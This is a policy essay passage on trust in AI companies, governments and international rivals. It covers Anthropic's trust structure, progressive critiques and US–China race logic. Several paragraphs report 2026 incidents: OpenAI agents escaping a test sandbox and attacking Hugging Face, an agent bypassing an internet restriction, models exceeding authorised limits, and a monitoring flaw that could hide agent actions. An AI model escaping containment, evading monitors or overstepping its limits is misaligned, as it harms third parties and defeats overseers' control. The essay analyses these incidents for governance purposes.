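Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, chose a different structure. It is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would choose a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority. The trustees don't run the company, and a very large majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe because the arrangement was experimental, but it also lets investors who agree with one another lawfully override the trustees. The trust has not faced a public conflict like the one at OpenAI, so people can judge its strength mostly from its documents.

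Anthropic has changed its written rules under pressure. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

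People who distrust companies can fairly cite this as the kind of failure they predicted, because Anthropic wrote the rule and then removed it when it might have become expensive. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a pause by one careful developer might only let less careful ones take the lead, which would not make anybody safer. That reasoning fits the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. If it is right, Anthropic may be sincere, but a pause would have to come from a government or an agreement among companies.

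### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them.

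The attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This counts against the argument from knowledge, since the developer took a week to learn what its systems had done, and the victim disclosed the attack first. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

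Both companies then stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI paused part of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters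 summarised.

These pauses are the best evidence so far for self-governance. The companies lost time against their rivals, no law required them to pause, and they did so sooner than an agency could probably have issued an order. The pauses weaken the claim that companies would never sacrifice a release. OpenAI has since cited them in a policy statement, promising to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe, "as we have done before".

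But the pauses in training came after incidents rather than preventing them. The companies also acted while politicians were threatening to regulate them, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution came from concern about the danger rather than fear of new laws. Most importantly, managers chose these pauses themselves, whereas in November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to impose a decision that managers and staff rejected. The pauses suggest that managers will sometimes stop when a danger has become visible and embarrassing, but they are little evidence of what happens when managers want to continue.

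### The call to pace development and the White House accord

Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which market optimists could read as a bid for a cartel, proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, developers would coordinate the speed of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days later that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

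On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general are narrower and cover only one company, but a court could enforce them. The accord may be enough for readers who think companies mean well and need only a common standard. Those who concluded from November 2023 that good intentions give way under commercial pressure will notice that it adds no penalty for companies that fail to keep their commitments.

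OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It first had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI gave this account on October 23, more than three weeks after the restart.

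A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The company had let outsiders look for problems, which one with something to hide would probably have avoided, and they found important ones. But METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs, so the public had only OpenAI's word for them, which falls short of Christiano's standard of externally verifiable results.

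## Progressive distrust of AI companies and of talk about extinction

Toner and McCauley concluded that AI companies cannot govern themselves, but they did not doubt that advanced AI could be dangerous. Another group of critics, mostly on the political left, distrusts the companies' warnings as much as their promises. Its best-known members include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google; the linguist Emily Bender; the sociologist Alex Hanna; and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022.

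These critics differ on details, but their shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies make money from products that already harm people through surveillance, discrimination, bad working conditions and concentrated economic power.
2. A rule about future systems costs a company less than a rule about a product it sells now.
3. Companies therefore gain when legislators spend their time on future systems.
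4. Warnings about extinction push legislators in that direction, whatever the motives of the people who give them.
5. Legislators should therefore discount the warnings and write rules that don't depend on the companies' good faith.

### Who gains from the warnings

In 2023, Bender and Hanna published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They argue that the real threat of AI is wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

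Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge describe in *Anti-Regulatory AI* how a technique that sounds protective can help a company keep using its customers' data. A company that wants to train a model on customer records can generate artificial records that resemble the real ones, then argue that privacy law, which protects information about identifiable people, no longer applies.

The second step is that rules on future models cost companies less than rules on products they already sell. A company that earns $1 billion a year from software that ranks job applicants could lose much of that income under a law that made it prove the software doesn't discriminate, while a law about models ten times larger than any in existence would cost it nothing this year. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noticed that when OpenAI called for regulation in 2023, it always attached a qualifier, such as "artificial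 general intelligence" or models above some threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. She thought that companies expected regulation anyway and supported some measures to head off bolder ones.

Bender and Hanna also think that talk of doom works as advertising. Their book *The AI Con*, as Horgan summarises it in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, argues that saying a product might kill everyone implies that it is extraordinarily powerful and that the public must rely on its makers to keep it under control. Bender repeated the point to the BBC in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her saying that the companies' claims of power were unsubstantiated and drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

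Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the ambition to build AGI to a set of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements variously hope for enhanced humans, space settlement or superhuman machines, or give great weight to the distant future. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They believe that the movement to build AGI still carries the eugenicists' prejudices, builds systems that harm marginalised groups, and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

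Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that apparent opponents in Silicon Valley often share assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen wants it to speed up, yet both expect AI to transform the world and think that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists fear advanced AI without being transhumanists. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual, since someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they hold an ideology about the far future.

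Where an idea came from and who profits from it don't settle whether it is true. Suppose Ruth has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, partly because the heads of AI companies have warned about it. If she becomes convinced that they would have given the same warnings about a harmless technology, she should remove whatever their warnings added to her estimate, but she has no reason to go lower. The argument about motives can make company statements worthless as evidence, but it can't make them evidence that AI is safe.

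Bender and Hanna dismiss the risk of extinction partly because they think the technology is nothing like a mind that could threaten anyone. That is a belief about AI, so distrust of companies alone doesn't explain their position, though it does explain how strict they want the rules to be. If new evidence convinced them that the danger was real, they would probably still want strict laws on AI companies, but they might want those laws to cover frontier models too.

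### Strong government from people who distrust the police

AI Now, the campaign group Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) turned the argument into a programme in 2023. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* borrows its name from computer security, where a zero-trust network checks every request, even one that comes from inside. The text observes that industry leaders warn of extinction and publicly call for regulation while they lobby privately against meaningful accountability. It sets out three principles:

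- Government should start by vigorously enforcing the laws that already exist.
- New rules should be bold, easy to administer and clear about what they forbid.
- Companies should have to prove, at each stage of an AI system's life, that it is not harmful.

According to Portnox's *The Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, the forbidden uses would include emotion recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them). The coalition modeled its third principle on drug approval, according to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

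Progressives who distrust the police and the armed forces still want to give the state more power over technology, partly because a person can trust a civil rights office to investigate discrimination without trusting a police department with face recognition. Their programme also restricts the state itself, since a ban on predictive policing takes a tool away from police as well as from the companies that sell it. A clear ban also requires less trust in officials than a licence does, as supporters of a pause argue too. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech called the idea that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate a fiction that would leave Big Tech to write its own rules.

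The drug-approval model fits this reasoning badly. An FDA reviewer weighs benefits against side effects, mostly using trials that the manufacturer ran, rather than applying a bright line. This gives her the kind of discretion that both this camp and libertarians expect industry to capture. Testing would be harder still for AI. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres contrast systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard principles, with undefined systems such as AGI, which nobody can properly test for safety. If they are right, an honest approval office would have to refuse every general-purpose model. The result would be close to the ban on superintelligence that many people worried about extinction want, though Gebru and Torres get there without believing in the extinction risk.

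A different weakness of the first principle is that existing laws do little if the government won't enforce them. Birhane and colleagues report that the current US administration has halted, dropped or withdrawn hundreds of enforcement cases against companies. A libertarian would say that this is what happens to agencies, and that progressives keep giving power to a state their opponents will run half the time.

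Progressives have two answers to this. Birhane and colleagues recommend public pressure from outside, through unions, lawsuits, investigative journalism and independent audits. They cite campaigners who helped persuade the US government in 2021 to support a temporary waiver of international patent rules on Covid-related products. The other answer is to put the burden of proof on companies. If a company needs approval before it can sell a product, an idle agency keeps new products off the market, whereas it would let them all through if companies could sell anything the government hadn't forbidden. Requiring approval protects the public from a neglectful agency, but not from one that approves whatever is submitted by companies it favors.

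### Do companies welcome rules about the future?

The record only partly fits the second and third steps of the argument, which imply that companies will support rules on hypothetical systems and resist rules on present products. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it dealt with catastrophic harm. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's response to the bill, in which he gave the "nascency" of the science of testing as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early. OpenAI had made a similar point to federal officials in 2023. The companies seem to resist binding rules of either kind and to prefer voluntary ones.

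Yew and Judge give a better account of how safety talk could help with that. In their view, companies present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough for the public to rely on, which supports a voluntary promise to add safeguards when a model reaches some threshold. The companies also describe the science as young, which supports waiting before making the promise compulsory. Government institutes and universities then work to improve the tests, often with the companies' help or money, and their involvement makes the voluntary system look more official. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a bigger fire has no fuel. They note that Anthropic said in 2023 that its safety policy would not alter current uses of its model Claude.

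Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies' stated reasons are false. They also treat end-to-end encryption, which Whittaker's organisation Signal exists to provide, as a technique that can spare a company the cost of answering official requests for messages. A practice can both protect people and reduce a company's legal burden, so the reduced burden is poor evidence about whether the practice protects people.

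The companies have since shown more restraint than one would expect from this account. They paused training in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. A progressive critic could still point out that the shelved model had not yet been released and that older models stayed on sale.

Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 news articles about AI regulation, 75 of them Reuters reports from around three global AI summits, looking for narratives that served to justify corporate influence. They found 11 recurring narratives in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Extinction was not among the 11, although one of the summits was the British one of November 2023, where catastrophic risk was the main subject. These results suggest that companies' usual case against regulation is economic.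 However, the count depends on what journalists chose to report, which articles the researchers picked and what they recognised as self-serving, so it doesn't measure how often companies mention extinction in private meetings.

AI Now has shifted its attention in the same direction. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* focuses on how regulation is portrayed as needless bureaucracy that holds back innovation, and describes a total reversal in the federal government's stance. Sam Altman also reversed his position, asking Congress for regulation in 2023 and telling it in May 2025 that none was needed, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). By September 2026 he was asking for oversight again. West's explanation fits all three dates, since Altman asked for rules when they seemed likely and stopped when they seemed less likely. But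 his company's agents also attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and a sincerely alarmed executive would have asked for oversight then too.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms has support outside the progressive camp. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords has called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper adds that people in poorer countries would bear much of the immediate harm.

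Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific, a paid survey panel, and balanced for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Two other groups read five about immediate problems, such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

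The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one shown if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

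| Study | Participants | What they rated about immediate harms | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2, May 2024 | the same | Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
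| 3, June 2024 | the same | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3, June 2024 | the same | Impact if they occur (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the effects is in the negative direction that would suggest extinction talk crowds out other worries, and it falls just short of statistical significance. It disappeared in the third study, which had more participants. All of them were American, so nobody has checked whether the effect would return among British participants. Whichever headlines they had read, people in that study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

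The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes a person stop caring about bias or jobs. However, participants saw only five headlines, so the experiments don't show what years of such coverage would do. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

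The experiments show much less about legislators. A participant can rate two dangers at 8 out of 10 without giving up anything, but a committee that has time for ten hearings on AI and holds six on superintelligence has only four left for other topics. Officials also have to decide which experts to hire, which researchers to fund and whose calls to return. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open its effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To study those effects, researchers would need to compare hearings, budgets and bills from before and after extinction became a popular subject in 2023, and estimate what legislators would have done otherwise.

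The events of late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. At the British summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risk. The clearest recent setback for rules on present uses of AI is a European Union decision, in force since July 2026, to postpone several duties for high-risk systems. Social Europe (2026) places it among efforts to lighten regulation for the sake of productivity, science and military advantage, reasons unrelated to extinction.

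*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that talk of extinction produced hype and investment. It argues that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT produced the investment, and the investment made more people worry about extinction. It also grants that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from present harms, a part of the progressive case that doesn't depend on what anyone says about extinction.

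### People with no stake, and rules that serve both concerns

Many people who warn of extinction gain nothing from the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI systems could escape meaningful human control. A profit motive does not easily explain warnings from people who gave up well-paid jobs to deliver them.

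Progressive critics can answer that a sincere person may still be useful to an industry, as the Baptists were to the bootleggers. They also doubt that academic experts are as independent as they look. Birhane and colleagues quote Whittaker's remark that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims", because they control the tools and software researchers depend on. This argument is a reason to examine experts' funding, but taken too far, it would also discredit the progressives' own researchers, who work in the same field. Yew and Judge are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose founder, Stuart Russell, is among the best-known scientists to warn about extinction.

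Another reply is that people don't have to choose. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why anyone shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, people who distrust health officials because of AI-made propaganda might respond badly to an engineered pandemic.

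Some rules address both current harms and the risk of extinction. Protection for whistleblowers would help an employee who finds that a hiring model rejects disabled applicants, and also one who finds that a new model hides its actions from monitors. Incident reports and outside audits also serve both concerns. Other rules serve only one. A ban on emotion recognition does nothing about engineered pathogens, and a limit on the computing power used for training would not affect a landlord's screening software. The two camps compete when a legislature has time for only one of these rules.

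### Both concerns in one senator

A progressive politician can distrust AI companies and still believe that their technology could be catastrophic. Senator Bernie Sanders has campaigned against the power of large corporations throughout his career, and he has warned that AI will cost workers their jobs. In 2026 he also called AI an unprecedented threat and a national emergency, and he and Casar introduced the bill that would ban superintelligence.

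The bill follows parts of the Zero Trust programme. Its licensing rules put the burden of proof on companies, and its ban on superintelligence is at least meant as a bright line. But training a program that matches faces or ranks job applicants takes a tiny fraction of the 10²⁵ operations at which the House version starts to apply, so the bill would not cover such a program unless a company built it on a model that large. West's complaint about OpenAI's thresholds in 2023 therefore also applies to this bill, although OpenAI didn't write it.

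Voters may care more about the harms that the threshold leaves out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in tests that public concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and say that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Social Europe reports a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, from 2024 and 2025, in which a majority in each country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when respondents imagined job losses that brought firms no extra profit, and lowest when they imagined new jobs alongside the losses. A pause on frontier models would do little for workers replaced by software that is already on sale.

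## Trust in the national-security state and distrust of foreign rivals

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop American companies, and many of its opponents ask what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. The answer can matter more than how much anyone trusts a licensing office. If half of Ruth's 10 percent comes from projects abroad that American law can't reach, a working licensing rule removes a quarter of the total risk instead of half, and the trust she needs in the office rises from 0.375 to about 0.55. At 0.6 she still narrowly supports the bill. If slowing American developers would also let a less careful rival take the lead, adding three points to the risk, even a perfectly run office would remove only 2.5 points, so no amount of trust in the office would justify the rule.

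People who see AI mainly as a contest between countries distrust rival governments, but they disagree about what their own government should do. Some want it to run or guard the most advanced AI, while others want it to stay out of the companies' way so that the companies can win.

### A government project or no brakes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for state control in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

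His reasons are mostly about what companies can't do. He thinks start-ups will fail to stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he says the special boards meant to restrain AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doesn't expect ordinary regulation to cope either, because he thinks the critical year will be more like fighting a war than setting safety standards.

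Aschenbrenner says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he felt the same about AI until he joined an AI lab. He recalls that early official support for the atomic bomb was so weak that Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. He trusts the checks that he says have restrained American governments for centuries, including courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He therefore wants the project "regardless of the Administration". His account counts against the strong claim about trust, since he reports that his distrust of government gave way once he saw the labs from inside.

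The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, but warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

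Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the opposite wing's view at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this together with his warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries. President Trump went further in September 2026, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). In Schneier's terms, Trump was asking the public for interpersonal trust in one man, whereas Aschenbrenner relies on a system that should work whoever is in office.

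The belief that China steals American AI is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies only on speed. If spies can copy each new model within weeks, developing models faster without better security gives the United States no lasting lead.

### American policy since 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without it, but it did not become law. The administration then turned to the courts, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

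By mid-2026 hacking by AI had become a security problem that the administration could not leave entirely to companies. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, then put it off, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes. On June 2 he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

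1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count.
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

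Every step the order sets out for developers is voluntary. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot treat the order as a licensing power, though Congress could still create one.

The executive order depends on trust in both the NSA's testers and the companies, since a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that taking part may become an industry norm, which would make declining more conspicuous. The tests cover only hacking, so they would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but could not break into computers.

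### Why rivals might defect

According to the race argument, whoever first builds very powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage, and China will keep building it regardless of what it promises, so a country that slows down alone gives China the lead. Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on what winning would be worth. The table gives invented values, from the American point of view, for two beliefs about the technology. Higher values are better.

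| What the two countries do | The winner keeps control of its AI | The winner probably loses control of its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The US races, China holds back | 4 | 2 |
| The US holds back, China races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. Trust in China is therefore irrelevant, because racing is better even if China is certain to keep its word. In the right-hand column, holding back is best if China does the same. If t is the chance that China keeps its word, holding back is worth 3t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better when t is above one half.

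Two Americans who distrust Beijing equally can therefore disagree because only one of them thinks a superintelligence would obey whoever built it. Arguments about China's character would not settle their disagreement.

### How far verification can replace trust

Inspections can change these values. If inspectors would catch a Chinese breach early enough for the United States to recover almost all the lost ground, so that being cheated is worth 0.8 instead of 0, the trust needed in the right-hand column falls from one half to about one sixth. Inspections also reduce the reward for cheating. If China could respond just as quickly to an American breach, the 4 in the middle column might fall to 2, making the two columns the same.

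Large training runs are fairly easy to notice. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, enough electricity for more than 30,000 American homes. This assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling, roughly the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. More efficient chips and algorithms make runs easier to hide every year.

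Satellites can detect that a building uses power, but not what its chips are computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would give inspectors a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the record could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Countries would not have to rely on a rival's promises, but each would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips or the count of them, and that inspectors would not steal its secrets.

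### China's conduct and the September dialogue

China already restricts its own AI companies. Since August 2023 it has required firms whose chatbots could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which is closer to licensing than anything in Order 14409. Rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some custom agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). China also signed the declaration on catastrophic AI risk at the British summit in 2023, and a year later Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

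China's domestic rules show that Beijing will sometimes slow its companies. However, they were written largely to control what the public sees and hears, they require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. They are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat military projects or a promise to a rival. A more relevant precedent is the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of breaking the deal. Chinese negotiators could also reasonably wonder whether the next American president would honor an agreement made by this one, since the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

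After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The reported commitments are to talk and keep a channel open, and they don't limit anyone's training runs. A day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

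Governments that distrust each other can still benefit from an incident channel. If American agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Sharing details of safety tests would require more trust. Caroline Zier, who leads national security initiatives at OpenAI, told a conference in November that American negotiators should consider what they could expect in return for any information they shared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

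### Would removing the brakes create a lead?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation fails to serve it. His argument doesn't require trust in China. He identifies three assumptions behind what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed improves security overall.

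Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which is a good reason to doubt a permanent American lead. It may not persuade Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive because he expects AI to speed up its own improvement enormously. A narrow gap could also make the leader less careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model.

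On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can prompt invention. He admits that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. Findings about rules on car exhausts are only a rough guide to the effects of a rule that delays an AI training run by six months.

His best argument is against the third. Without screening of DNA orders and tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, faster progress helps terrorists and hostile states as well as the army. Screening works no matter which country built the model a customer used to design a pathogen. So someone who expects China to cheat on every agreement can still support a screening rule, because it doesn't require American developers to slow down.

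### Deterrence as a substitute for trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs no goodwill between rivals. Any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect others to sabotage the project, first by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, then by cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, by bombing them. This threat would deter countries from trying. They think a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke such sabotage, so they disagree with the commission.

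In the middle column of the table, a country that races while its rival holds back gets 4. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, its expected payoff from racing falls below the 3 it gets from mutual restraint once the chance of sabotage is above one in four. Each government has to trust its own spies to find a rival's project and its own saboteurs to stop it.

The scheme is weakest where it departs from nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether a new data centre was a bid for dominance. A false alarm could then start the conflict the scheme is supposed to prevent.

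### Whom other countries trust

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they give up building their own and accept safety rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Both plans depend on what other countries think of the powers in charge.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 countries, between February and May 2026, whether they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A median of 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the EU. In spring 2025, people in 25 countries had tended to trust the EU most, then the United States, then China.

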